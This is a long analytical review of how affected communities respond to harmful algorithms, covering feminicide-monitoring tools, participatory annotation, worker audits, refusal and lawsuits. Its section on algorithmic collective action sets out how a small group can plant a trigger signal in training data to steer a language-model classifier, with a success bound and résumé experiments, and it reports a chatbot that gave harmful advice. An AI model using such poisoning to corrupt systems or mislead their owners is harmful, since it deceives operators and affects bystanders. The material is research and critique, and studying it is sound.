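These numbers are small but consistent with what the groups said in discussions. Dogan suggests that the English training articles may have included too few about Black and Indigenous women, and that journalists often don't write about these victims at all and write about them differently when they do. Dogan concludes that participation cannot fully prevent a model from failing people who face more than one form of discrimination.

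The team then built separate models with the groups that the first model had failed. To find police killings of women, for example, one model identifies articles about police violence, and another, trained only on such articles, picks out those about feminicide. Bhargava and colleagues report that in early evaluations the new models returned a much higher proportion of relevant articles, but they give no figures. The models can't find deaths that the press ignored, and the software can't collect what some Black and Indigenous outlets publish through Facebook, text-message groups or PDF files.

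By 2022 the researchers had set up the alert for 26 groups, and it was processing around 100,000 articles a day. About 15,000 articles a day matched the search for Women Count USA, which records killings of women and girls across the country. The model kept fewer than 1% of them, or roughly 140. The group's founder reported finding 38 cases in one week, from sources she had never seen before. An Argentine group, Mujeres de Negro Rosario, said the tool saved time and reduced emotional strain. These are good reasons to think the alert helps the groups it suits, though none of the figures measures how many killings it misses.

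Activists had much less control over keeping the system running. It depends on servers belonging to the researchers at MIT and Northeastern University, and on outside news services. One of those services had serious problems in late 2021 and early 2022. The alert delivered nothing for more than three months, and many people stopped using it. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled who should own and govern the system in the long run.

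### Labelling the news together

The same network later turned to the way newspapers report these killings. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out whether software could help journalists avoid harmful habits such as blaming the victim. They first needed a set of articles labelled for good and bad practices. Companies often give such labelling, known as annotation, to low-paid workers who apply somebody else's categories. The team invited activists, journalists and researchers to work on the categories as well as apply them, and 79 people from 35 countries took part between December 2024 and October 2025.

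The first workshop took place online in English, Spanish and Portuguese, with live interpretation. Although 113 people had registered, 50 attended, of whom 60% spoke Spanish, 32% English and 8% Portuguese. After short talks about AI and the project, the participants split into single-language groups of five to ten. Each person read and labelled one to three articles, and the group discussed the results. The session ended with feedback, a tribute to victims and survivors, and a breathing exercise.

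The organisers had drafted the categories in English from existing guidelines for journalists and then translated them. One example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse killing women. Participants disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of a crime. The organisers gave up on creating one set of categories that would work everywhere.

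They decided instead to limit how much cultural variation each discussion had to cover, which they call "bounding" context. A Spanish workshop in May 2025 had 31 participants, and an English one in July had 14. Each began with a preparatory meeting, and participants sent in articles from their own regions. At the two-hour workshop a few weeks later, groups of three to five people from the same country or region labelled articles and debated the categories. They then discussed what technology might help and what they feared from it.

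Participants in the Mexican group noticed that an article about the killing of a sex worker kept lowering her moral standing while raising the man's status from "client" to "banker". They proposed labels for how an article portrays the perpetrator. A Caribbean group discussed a Cuban report that a man had struck a woman with "several machete blows". One participant had labelled the phrase as sensationalism. Others argued that naming the weapon also marked a poor community as violent, and she came to agree. The discussion broadened the definition of "othering", the category for language that presents people as alien.

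Gao and colleagues sought what they call "tactical consensus", in which participants negotiate categories that are consistent enough for software to use in a particular setting, without claiming that they hold everywhere. Participants in the Spanish-language workshop, most of them from Latin America, reached a workable version. Those in the English-language workshop found it harder, because they came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and mostly spoke English as a second language. One participant from Egypt pointed out that English coverage there was usually more progressive than Arabic coverage, so English articles alone would give a misleading picture.

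After the workshops, 18 Spanish speakers and 10 English speakers continued labelling articles on their own. Each completed between 1 and 60, with an average of 15.5. A group chat, a weekly video call and a shared notice board let them ask questions, suggest changes and support one another. Gao and colleagues concluded that people should be able to choose how deeply to take part, because reading about killings is distressing and not everyone wants a role at every stage.

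The organisers found payment difficult. They did not pay anyone for the first workshop, partly because it was an introduction and partly because their universities would have struggled to pay so many people in different countries. For the later workshops, participants received $60 for the preparatory meeting and main session together, and group leaders received $100. Everyone who continued labelling received $40, and those who labelled at least five articles got a further $50 to $150. The organisers had promised to pay for this stage but did not say how much at the start.

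The organisers chose this structure to recognise extra work without paying purely by volume. As a result, a person who labelled 60 articles could earn at most $190, or about $3 an article, while someone who labelled one received $40. The organisers considered asking participants what would be fair but decided against it, believing that budgets and university rules left participants little to influence and that a consultation would only burden them. This meant that people who could rewrite the categories had no say in their own pay. Some payments also arrived late. Most of the feedback on pay was positive, though Gao and colleagues recognise that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

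The project has so far produced a dataset and a community, but no finished AI tool. Participants worried that AI would make stories more alike or introduce false information. One hoped that working on the data would teach people enough about media coverage to make an AI system unnecessary. In the feedback survey, participants gave an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 for whether they had gained knowledge relevant to their work. The study did not test whether any newspaper changed its reporting.

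### Restoration and transformation

In *Counting Feminicide*, D'Ignazio (2024) argues that data work should pursue restorative and transformative justice together, an approach she calls restorative/transformative data science. It aims to help communities heal from violence and recover their dignity and rights (the restorative part), and to end the inequality that makes the violence possible (the transformative part).

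A record of a killing that includes the woman's name, age and story can help her family and community remember her. Counted with hundreds of others, it can also show that the killings form a pattern and support a campaign for a new law. A list of wrongful debts could help the welfare claimant in a similar way. It would help the office find and repay each person, and it would also show whether the matching software kept making the same mistake.

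The two aims can conflict, however. A campaign for legal reform needs totals that officials will accept, so activists have to exclude deaths that fall outside the definition. A family whose daughter's death is excluded may feel that the activists have repeated the state's neglect. The details that make a memorial personal can also invade a family's privacy. Relatives therefore need some say over what a database contains, particularly if its purpose is to help them heal.

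There is better evidence for restoration than for transformation. Activists can say whether the work helps them honour the dead, but it's difficult to isolate the effect of a database on the law. D'Ignazio and colleagues credit feminist mobilisation, including the protests under the slogan *Ni una menos* ("not one woman less") that began in Argentina in 2015, with contributing to laws and national plans against violence. Counterdata was only one part of that movement.

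### Conflict, scale and exposure

The principles help a team notice disagreements but not decide whose view should prevail. Newspapers in some countries name murdered women to honour them. South Korean media usually withhold names to protect families, and for some Aboriginal groups in Australia, naming the dead breaks a serious taboo. Embracing pluralism requires a team to listen to all of these views, but the team still has to write one instruction for each label. Similarly, one participant in the European group at the English workshop found the graphic detail in an article excessive, yet as a researcher she had used such details to piece together a man's coercive control of his victim.

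Tactical consensus lets the people involved settle such matters locally, though it worked best where they already had much in common. Gao and colleagues admit that their participants' shared feminist commitments reduced friction. They also suggest preserving disagreement in the data, such as by recording why each person chose a label. That may work for research, but a record of disagreement doesn't help a claimant who needs money, and a compensation office must eventually decide whether to pay her.

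Governments have another reason to want agreement on definitions. *Strategies to overcome barriers to the statistical representation of femicide data* calls unified definitions an essential first step towards recognising femicide globally. Activists who doubt that one definition can fit everywhere are right that it would leave out some killings. Data Against Feminicide accepts standards "where appropriate", and D'Ignazio (2021), in a presentation on gender statistics, proposed tools that let each group keep its own definition. Recording a shared set of basic facts, with room for local categories, would partly meet both needs, although somebody would have to negotiate which facts to include.

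Scale is a harder problem. Software can scan 100,000 articles a day, but the groups that most needed help required their own models. Splitting the annotation workshops by language doubled the organisers' work, and they were still considering whether they could manage another in Portuguese. Klein and D'Ignazio concede that small groups have even less chance of influencing large language models, because only organisations with enormous amounts of data and computing power can train them.

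Supporters would reply that scale was never the purpose. Yuce (2026), in *Catherine D'Ignazio, Counting Feminicide*, describes the book's approach as oriented away from prediction and scale. This defence is reasonable for a local memorial or a specialist database, but less satisfactory when a government has wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people who all need an answer. A smaller group might then design the rules and a large organisation apply them, but claimants would need a way to check that the organisation had followed the rules.

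Collecting more data can also endanger the people it describes. Klein and D'Ignazio call this the "paradox of exposure", in which those with the most to gain from being counted may also face the most danger from it. A register of women living with violent partners could help a city plan its refuges but also help a partner find someone who had fled. Data about people who have been killed can also harm living people. In the Caribbean group, a participant from Puerto Rico explained that recording locations helps to map killings, but that when a news report names a poor neighbourhood, readers call everyone there violent.

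Collecting more data may also fail to show what happened. Tools for assessing domestic violence often draw on police, health and child-welfare records, according to research published by Data & Society, a research institute. Many of the women in that research only gradually recognised their treatment as violence, so they may never have reported it in a way those records would capture. An agency could monitor these women more closely and still misunderstand their situation.

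Klein and D'Ignazio respond that a team should consider the possible harms with the community before collecting any data, and accept that the answer may be not to collect it. The *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, a declaration by feminist scholars, makes refusal its starting point. The feminicide alert avoids some of the danger because it uses already published newspaper articles. But collecting scattered reports in a searchable database makes the details easier to find, so the activists still have to choose which ones to publish.

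### Who has tested the method

Most of the evidence comes from people who developed or adopted the framework. D'Ignazio co-wrote the original book, the interview study, the annotation workshop study, and the papers on the alert by Suresh et al. and Bhargava et al. Helena Suárez Val, who has monitored feminicide in Uruguay for more than ten years, co-wrote several of these works. The organisers recruited many participants through their own network, and people who disliked the approach had little reason to join.

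The researchers are open about these ties and argue that nobody studies such work from a neutral position. Their involvement had practical advantages, since activists may speak more freely to people they have worked with for years. They also published unfavourable results, including the alert's failure for three of its seven pilot groups and their own difficulties with payment.

Independent work supports part of the case for data feminism. *Breaking the silence on femicide* describes feminist activists in Turkey who use digital platforms to archive killings of women and mobilise others, and in India the group Tattle has involved activists in labelling online abuse. Counterdata projects in Ciudad Juárez and elsewhere show that affected people and their allies can produce valuable data without professional data scientists. But these projects began long before *Data Feminism* appeared, so their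 achievements can't count as evidence for its seven principles.

The pilot doesn't isolate the effect of participation either. Some groups might have saved as much time with a good news filter a company had designed without them. A more informative trial would give similar groups two filters, one they had helped design and one they hadn't, and compare the cases each filter found, the time it took and whether the groups were still using it a year later.

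## Protest, community audits, refusal and collective action

Unlike the activists who monitor feminicide, most people harmed by an algorithm have no researchers willing to build software with them, and the organisation running the system has not asked for their help. Some still work around the system, gather evidence, protest or stop cooperating. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) calls these "responses from below" because they come from people with no direct control over a system's design or use.

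### Nine responses and three strategies

DeVrio and colleagues collected 96 documented cases from research, news and social media. They identified 169 responses in these cases, sorted them into nine types and asked how each type dealt with power. People protected themselves or others from harm, put pressure on those in control, or built up the strength to do either later. Many responses combined two of these strategies.

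| Type of response | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working around the harm | Protecting | Delivery workers in China took shortcuts they knew instead of the platform's routes |
| Taking legal action | Pressuring | Business owners filed almost 700 reports about Yelp with a US regulator |
| Investigating the system | Strengthening | A person in Rotterdam requested the data behind their welfare-fraud score |
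| Impairing the system | Protecting, pressuring | Amazon drivers put stickers over cameras that monitored their driving |
| Depriving it of data or custom | Protecting, pressuring | Facebook users logged out for a week |
| Confusing it | Protecting, pressuring | Uber and Lyft drivers switched off their apps together to push up fares |
| Complaining to those in charge | Protecting, pressuring | YouTube creators appealed when software wrongly cut off their advertising income |
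| Publicising the harm | Pressuring, strengthening | LGBTQ+ YouTube creators described automated restrictions on Twitter |
| Organising with others affected | Protecting, strengthening | Content moderators in Africa formed a union |

Protection usually brings the quickest relief. When guests noticed that Booking.com gave hotels higher overall ratings than they had intended, some adjusted the scores they entered to get the rating they wanted. But the site's lowest possible rating was 2.5, so they could not give a hotel a 2. Their adjustments also left the system's rules in place, so the next person to review a bad hotel had the same problem.

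Pressure is meant to change the system itself, and the 2020 protests against calculated A-level grades show how quickly it can work. The Cambridge exam board withdrew the grades within six days, after demonstrations that the press covered widely. The protesters had unusual advantages. They received their results together, so thousands discovered the problem at once, and they already knew others in the same position from school. The boards also held teachers' estimates that could replace the calculated grades. Even so, the protests came too late to undo the algorithm's influence on those estimates.

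Residents of San Diego who feared that the city's "smart" streetlights would become a surveillance network built their strength gradually. They began by reading documents about the programme and learned to put their objections in terms officials would recognise. They formed a coalition called TRUST San Diego, wrote a policy report and lobbied the city council. This gave them better arguments and more allies, but the council still had the power to decide.

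DeVrio and colleagues did not assess how well any of the responses worked, so their collection doesn't show campaigners which tactic to choose. They also looked only for documented cases, and private acts of resistance, such as giving a website a false birthday, rarely leave a record. Many of the cases came from richer countries, and a protest that succeeds in one country may be dangerous in another.

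### Proving that a system does harm

An organisation can dismiss one complaint as bad luck, so people usually have to show that the same thing happens to others. How they do this depends on whether they can use the system themselves.

In 2020, Twitter users began to suspect that the algorithm that cropped large pictures for previews favoured white faces. They posted pictures that contained both a Black face and a white one to see which the preview would keep, then developed and tested other explanations. DeVrio and colleagues call this an "everyday algorithm audit", in which people investigate a system through ordinary use. Because such an audit has no fixed sample, the users' posts could show a troubling pattern but couldn't establish how often it occurred. People were also probably more likely to share a striking result than a dull one.

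Twitter nonetheless said immediately that it was prioritising work on the bias, and it later stopped using the algorithm to crop pictures, as *The Fall of an Algorithm* recounts. The users achieved this without a court or a regulator, but they relied on the company being willing to listen. After Elon Musk took over Twitter, he disbanded its AI ethics team.

Zoom's users had a more typical experience. Several noticed that the video service's virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin, but the company responded only when one post about it went viral. It then invited the man who wrote the post to a private call. The call convinced him that Zoom was serious about the problem, but the company made no public commitment that others could hold it to.

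Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, had paid its workers $5 plus 7.5% of each order. In 2020 it was introducing a new pay model city by city without explaining the calculation. No single worker could see the pattern, so workers needed to pool their records. *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0* tells workers how to check the effect on their own pay. They texted an automated service, named the area where they worked and shared screenshots of their order history. Software read the figures and compared each payment with what the old formula would have produced.

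Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, developed the tool with non-profit worker groups, as Calacci and Pentland describe in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*. One partner, Coworker.org, published *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. Its database held 6,503 records from 213 workers, 41% of whom earned less than they would have under the old formula. An MIT Media Lab write-up gives the same percentage for 94 workers and 3,475 records. Noor reports in *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* that workers who lost money earned an average of 11% less per trip. On a $100 order, which used to pay $12.50, a cut of that size would cost the worker about $1.38.

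Shipt defended the new model, saying that some orders might pay more and others less, but that average base pay had stayed about the same. Noor notes that the workers' findings are consistent with this. An average can stay the same while a large minority loses money, and the workers pooled their records to find out how large that minority might be. The 41% figure is still uncertain, because workers who suspected a pay cut had the most reason to send in their records. The audit also did not oblige Shipt to publish its formula or negotiate over it.

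People assessed by a government system often can't test it. For example, a claimant whose welfare office confused her with another woman cannot enter different names into the matching software to see what happens. *The Fall of an Algorithm* describes two ways around this. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and outside researchers worked with home care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed care allocation system would affect them. In Spain, a non-profit telephoned women whom the police had assessed with an algorithm that predicts repeated domestic violence, and asked about their experiences. Both methods depend on finding the people affected and getting their consent, which takes time and money that a lone claimant is unlikely to have.

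### Refusing a system

Audits often lead to demands for repair. If an audit finds that software recognises white faces better than Black ones, the obvious demand is that it recognise everyone equally well, but some people don't want it to recognise them at all.

The Feminist Data Manifest-No, which a group of feminist scholars drafted, states their position in general terms as a set of refusals, each paired with a commitment. For example, its signatories refuse to assume that the harm done by data means the same thing for everyone everywhere, and they commit to recognising how past violence and exploitation have left some communities more vulnerable. The pairing responds to the common complaint that refusal offers nothing in place of what it rejects.

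Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brooklyn, opposed their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrances. They worked with a legal group and protested on the pavement outside. More accurate software would have helped a tenant who feared that the door would fail to recognise her, but it would have left a tenant who didn't want the landlord to record her comings and goings worse off, because the system would have recorded them more reliably. Campaigners elsewhere, including in Detroit, have raised similar objections to police use of facial recognition.

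The two demands also call for different arguments. Someone who asks for a system to be repaired accepts its purpose and usually has to prove that it makes mistakes. The owner can then fix those mistakes, declare the matter closed and keep the system. Someone who asks an organisation not to deploy a system questions the system's purpose or the organisation's right to that much power, so the error rate may be irrelevant. The organisation then bears more of the burden of explaining why it needs the system.

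Repairing a system is sometimes better than abandoning it. After independent researchers found flaws in a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, its developer, Epic, rebuilt the model with different inputs and a different target. Few patients would be better off with no warning system than with a good one. The welfare claimant might feel the same about data matching if the office checked dates of birth as well as names and always had a person review the case before stopping a payment.

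Abandoning a system can also cause trouble. When courts ruled against algorithms that decided how much home care disabled people would receive, officials had to rush to set up another process and train people to do the assessments. A campaign against deployment is therefore easier to win, and safer for those who rely on the service, if campaigners propose an alternative. One care recipient in Arkansas, for example, asked the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by people.

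Refusal is harder for people acting alone. A driver who depends on a ride-hailing app for a living can't simply delete it, and one person who leaves a large social network has almost no effect on the company. Researchers have therefore asked how much influence people could gain by staying on these platforms and coordinating their actions.

### Changing what a model learns

In algorithmic collective action, a group of people coordinate how they use data to change the behaviour of a system that learns from it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) formalises the idea mathematically. In its model, a company trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels to data, such as skills to freelancers' résumés. Some freelancers form a collective and agree to change their résumés in the same way before the company trains on them.

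The collective may want to "plant a signal", which means teaching the classifier to link some feature with a label the collective has chosen. For example, the feature could be an unusual dash that human readers would barely notice, and the label "database administrator". In the more powerful version of the strategy, each member adds the dash to their résumé and also gets the chosen label attached to it in the training data. The collective succeeds to the extent that the trained classifier gives the label to any résumé with the dash.

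Hardt and colleagues proved a lower bound on that success, meaning a level below which it cannot fall if their assumptions hold. In the form that Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, use, the bound for a single collective is:

**S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ × [(Δ + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × [(1 − α) / α]**

The terms have the following meanings:

- **α** (alpha) is the collective's share of the people whose data the company uses for training.
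- **S(α)** is the probability that the classifier gives the chosen label to a randomly selected person's data after someone adds the signal.
- **ξ** (xi) is an upper limit on the share of ordinary, unaltered data that already looks like data with the signal. A small ξ means that the signal is rare.
- **Δ** (delta) measures how strongly ordinary data count against the chosen label. For each possible entry with the signal, take the probability of its most likely label in ordinary data and subtract the probability of the chosen label. Δ is the largest such difference.
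- **ε** (epsilon) measures how far the classifier may be from the best possible one. For any entry with the signal, the classifier picks the most likely label according to probabilities that differ from the true ones by at most ε. It must be below 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an ε of 0.

The bound holds because a good classifier predicts the label that most entries with the signal have. Entries without the signal don't affect what it learns about the signal. All of the collective's entries have the chosen label, whereas ordinary entries with the signal may have others. If hardly anyone outside the collective uses the signal, even a small collective accounts for most of the entries that have it.

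Suppose 500 of 100,000 freelancers join, so α is 0.005 and (1 − α) / α is 199. Let the signal appear in at most one in 2,000 ordinary résumés (ξ = 0.0005), let Δ be 0.8 and assume a perfect classifier (ε = 0). The bound is then 1 − 0.0005 × 0.8 × 199, or about 0.92, so the collective can expect the classifier to give the label the collective wants to at least 92% of résumés with the signal. If ε were 0.05, the guarantee would fall to 90%. If ε stayed at 0 but the signal were ten times as common, the guarantee would fall to about 20%. A bound below zero would guarantee nothing, although the collective might still succeed.

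The formula also gives a "critical mass", the smallest collective that can reach a given level of success. With the perfect classifier in this example, 399 freelancers would be enough to guarantee 90% success. Hardt and colleagues corrected the original proof's treatment of imperfect classifiers in an August 2024 revision.

### The résumé experiment

To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues used 29,783 real résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict up to ten IT skills, and kept the rest for testing. Over more than 2,000 training runs, they varied how many résumés contained the signal, which was a rarely used dash inserted after every twentieth word.

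When the researchers changed both the text and the labels, they could consistently control the model's output with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Real freelancers may be unable to change labels, so the researchers also tried altering only the text of résumés that already had the target skill. This required about 10% of the résumés with that skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. The model then included the target skill among its predictions, but didn't reliably rank it first. Both strategies worked better on models that had trained for longer, as the theory predicts.

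These results are strong evidence that a small, coordinated change can redirect a classifier. They provide much less evidence about whether people could organise one, because the researchers altered the résumés themselves, so freelancers didn't have to find, persuade or trust one another.

Hardt and colleagues discuss part of that problem with a simple economic model. Each member gives up an amount c, in time or fees, and gets the full benefit of the collective's success, S(α). Someone who stays out still gets a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S(α) is greater than c / (1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, S(α) must exceed 0.4 before self-interest alone would bring anyone in. Until then, somebody has to pay or persuade people to join.

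### Work since 2025

Later research has made the theory more realistic but also found new obstacles. A real collective doesn't know values such as Δ in advance. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, show how members can pool their own data and calculate a guarantee before they alter anything, which is useful because altering data may put them at risk. More members give better estimates, so a group needs enough people in absolute terms as well as a sufficient share of the platform's users.

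Several groups may also act at once. Battiloro and colleagues add a penalty to the bound on success that grows when groups use overlapping signals to pursue different labels. If two groups of equal size attach the same signal to different labels, neither has any guarantee of success. Groups that share a target don't impose this penalty on each other, so a little negotiation could help both groups. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the statistical approach to several groups.

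Privacy protection can also hinder collective action. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) examines differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any individual. During training, it caps the influence of each person's data and adds random noise. Solanki and colleagues found, in theory and in simulations on several datasets, that this also weakens a collective's signal. A platform that adopts differential privacy to protect its users may therefore make it harder for them to influence the system together, though a collective can still succeed in some conditions.

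*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with a large music recommendation model, in which adding a single song to randomly chosen playlists in the training data made the model recommend that song more often. The researchers left building an app to coordinate real listeners for future work.

All these strategies depend on the company training its model on the altered data. It may instead use data it collected earlier, or wait for a newer model that resists the change. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) therefore proposes a method for a system that has finished training and treats some group badly. Members first send the system a set of public images and record its answers. They train an imitation of the system on those answers and use it to work out, for each kind of image, a faint pattern that steers the system towards the correct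 label. Each affected member then adds the relevant pattern to their own pictures before submitting them.

In tests on standard image collections, including one of faces, fairly small collectives closed most of the gap in accuracy between the worst-served group and the rest. People acting alone needed up to 308 times as many queries to do as well, and pooling could become more efficient than acting alone with as few as five to ten members. Unlike a planted signal, this method aims for the right answer. However, the group the system fails has to keep doing extra work indefinitely to get the service everyone else gets without it.

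Real campaigns have so far relied on simpler methods. In the #DeclineNow campaign, drivers for the delivery company DoorDash agreed to reject low-paying orders so that the company's algorithm would offer more. Uber and Lyft drivers raised fares by switching off their apps together, DeVrio and colleagues report, but ride-hailing companies went on using algorithms that pay drivers unequally. The higher fares were temporary, and the companies could still change the algorithms' rules.

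### What comes before an algorithm's abandonment

Even when users coordinate, they can rarely switch a system off themselves, so campaigners have to persuade or force its owner to do so. *The Fall of an Algorithm* reconstructs the history of 40 campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, and the rest were still in use. Across the campaigns, the paper identifies six phases, which could overlap, repeat or fail to occur.

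The first phase is discovery, when people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. This can take a long time. Pittsburgh experimented with crime-prediction software for more than a year before the public heard of it. In the second phase, diagnosis, critics gather evidence through audits or by asking how the system's owner made its decisions. Students at Carnegie Mellon University used a public records request to show that Pittsburgh had not meaningfully consulted the communities the software targeted.

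Critics then spread their findings (dissemination), and the owner responds (dialogue). Oregon officials had spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it, they decided to stop. Other owners attacked their critics. A user of Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, posted that it had given her harmful advice. An association vice-president publicly accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after other users objected. The association later withdrew the chatbot.

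In the fifth phase, decision, the owner repairs the system, abandons it or does nothing, unless a court or legislature decides instead. Owners voluntarily dropped most of the abandoned systems. Court cases generally took years. The last phase, death, covers what remains after a system is gone, including past decisions that nobody has reviewed.

The researchers also compared systems that were withdrawn quickly with those that lasted. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used to make decisions about other people, because consumers knew the product existed and could test it, complain about it or stop using it. A chatbot was easier to remove than an algorithm that a whole benefits office depended on. Public criticism was more likely to succeed than private complaints. Early notice also helped, since some owners who announced their plans dropped them before the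 system had harmed anyone.

The welfare claimant is at a disadvantage on almost every point of these comparisons. She doesn't use the software, may not know about it, can't test it and depends on an office that has built its work around the software. In Jordan, where an algorithm decides which families receive cash assistance, officials refused to release the poverty indicators it used, and the system was still running when the study ended.

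The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. Xiao and colleagues' much larger collection, in which only 4% of incidents ended in discontinuation, gives a better idea of how rare the outcome is. News reports and public statements may also leave out an owner's real reasons, such as the cost of keeping the system. These sources can show that a protest came before a decision, but that doesn't establish that the protest caused it.

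### Risks and unequal gains

People who resist a system often depend on the organisation that runs it. One Shipt worker described being temporarily suspended from the app after criticising the company's new logo. Acting as a group offers some protection, because a company can't easily suspend everyone, and an audit that pools workers' data doesn't require any of them to speak publicly. But a database of workers' pay and locations could identify the people who supplied it, and Calacci and Pentland count responsible data handling among the main difficulties of building tools for such audits.

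Some tactics may also harm bystanders. Sharing pay records does not harm the public, but passengers pay more when drivers create an artificial shortage, and pedestrians in Arizona who threw rocks at self-driving cars put the people inside at risk. Publicity can also cause harm. DeVrio and colleagues note that campaigns against Amazon for recommending products that people had used for suicide also made the method more widely known.

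Planting a signal in résumés raises a similar problem. If the classifier learns to label anyone who uses a particular dash a database administrator, an employer may interview someone unqualified, and a qualified applicant who doesn't know about the dash may lose the interview. Hardt and colleagues reply that their approach isn't hostile, since people are legitimately pursuing their own interests by coordinating their data. That is persuasive when a collective corrects an unfair result, but less so when it only gives its members an advantage over other people. Bhange and colleagues' method is easier to defend by this standard, because it aims for the correct label and had little effect on other categories of image.

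Some tactics carry more legal risk than others. Covering a camera or damaging a car could lead to dismissal or prosecution. A user who alters a playlist risks very little, but a welfare claimant who altered her wage records to confuse the matching software would give the office grounds for a real fraud case. Auditing can also be risky if a website's terms of service forbid it. A US court case increased protection for researchers and journalists who break such terms to investigate harmful systems, and DeVrio and colleagues want the same protection for the public. Without it, the people with the best reason to investigate may have less legal protection than the professionals who study them.

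Even a successful campaign may only move the problem elsewhere. Palo Alto and other cities dropped the crime-prediction product PredPol, but public records showed that its maker still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many previously undisclosed. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of PredPol's intellectual property and has kept versions of the software in use. A ban on the practice protects residents more than cancelling a contract does, because it also covers other suppliers. Somerville, Massachusetts, for example, banned city employees from using facial recognition before they had started.

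All these methods tend to benefit people who are already organised. Joining a collective makes sense only once it reaches a certain size, an audit needs someone to build the tool, and a campaign needs people who can read official documents and talk to journalists. According to DeVrio and colleagues, much of this work falls to marginalised communities, who already bear more of the harm, and their contribution tends to be overlooked when a company fixes the problem. People with even less time, security or command of the official language may never get their case documented.

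Outside support can narrow the gap, as it did at Shipt, where a doctoral student and a non-profit supplied skills the workers lacked. But the workers could at least find one another, whereas the woman with the wrongful £3,000 debt can't find others in her position, because only the welfare office knows whom else it has wrongly flagged. If each debt letter had to state how many people had received one and how to contact a claimants' association, recipients would start with some of the advantages the A-level students had.

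## Lawsuits, settlements and laws shaped by the people harmed

A court can order an organisation to hand over records that protesters and volunteer auditors never get to see. If the woman with the wrongful £3,000 debt sued the welfare office, a judge could make the office explain how its matching software worked, and perhaps reveal how many other people the software had wrongly flagged. The judge could also cancel the debt even if the office still believed she owed it. But she would first have to turn what happened into a claim the law recognises, and lawyers, funders and campaign groups usually do much of that work.

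### Turning an experience into a claim

*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides the redress process into four steps, which can overlap. A person works out that a system has harmed her, chooses where to seek redress, gathers evidence, and receives a decision that she may want to challenge.

The claimant could get stuck at the first step, since the letter demanding £3,000 may not mention software. At the second, an appeal within the benefits system may clear her debt fairly cheaply but leave the matching in place, whereas a court challenge to the matching could help everyone it affects but would cost far more. The office also holds most of the evidence she needs. Pi and Proctor argue that the time, money and expertise required can put redress beyond the reach of marginalised people.

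Her lawyer will also have to leave things out. Telling her landlord that the office suspected her of fraud may have upset her most. But a court reviewing the decision will mainly consider whether the office acted lawfully, so her witness statement may include only one line about the landlord. If she wins, the judgment will deal with the points her lawyer argued, and the court may have no power to order the apology she wanted.

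The people harmed can lose control of a case to the organisations that bring or fund it. A charity that brings test cases looks for clients whose circumstances suit the legal point it wants to establish. A funder may pay to challenge the software but not to argue over one family's rent. An individual client can refuse a settlement, although she may not be able to afford to continue. When a campaign group sues in its own name, the group is the client, and the people harmed have no formal veto over the settlement it accepts.

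### Amsterdam's Top400

*Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, describes an attempt to give people that influence anyway. The group's opponent was the city of Amsterdam. In 2015 the city created the Top400, a crime-prevention programme for young people, to complement the Top600, a list of young repeat offenders. The city could put a child with no conviction on the Top400. The criteria included being a suspect, changing schools often, having a sibling on the Top600, and having witnessed or suffered domestic violence. For two years the city used an algorithm to select young people for the Top400.

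The city, the police, schools, "street coaches" and dozens of other partners then monitored each child intensively. The programme mixed care with repression, and according to Bits of Freedom, it stigmatised young people and made them trust the government less. Nobody had properly evaluated it from the young people's point of view.

Several organisations formed a coalition against the programme. Fair Trials knew how campaigners had fought similar lists in Britain, and Controle Alt Delete brought the perspective of young people whom the Dutch police had harassed. Lawyers from the Public Interest Litigation Project (PILP) and the researcher Fieke Jansen used freedom of information law to obtain the city's policy documents. The coalition published its findings alongside *Mothers*, Nirit Peled's documentary about the families. The mayor kept defending the programme, so the coalition asked a lawyer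 whether it could sue, and the lawyer found grounds in data protection law, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and the right to private life.

PILP approached people who had been on the Top400 list and others from the affected community. Many agreed that somebody should act but didn't want a visible role, because they were now adults and wanted to leave the list behind. Several eventually joined an advisory group, which met before each new step, such as a letter to the city, a campaign or an approach to the media. The lawyers explained the options and their likely consequences, and the members described their experiences and said what would help most.

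After the mayor dismissed the report and the film, the group favoured strong legal action, but its members feared exposure and many were still living with trauma. The coalition therefore planned for Bits of Freedom to sue, represented by PILP, so that no young person had to appear by name. Dutch law allows organisations to sue on behalf of a wider interest.

The coalition sent the city four demands:

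- stop covert observation by street coaches;
- end the broad, compulsory sharing of information between the programme's director and schools;
- compensate the people whom the algorithm had selected;
- publicly acknowledge that selecting them this way was unethical.

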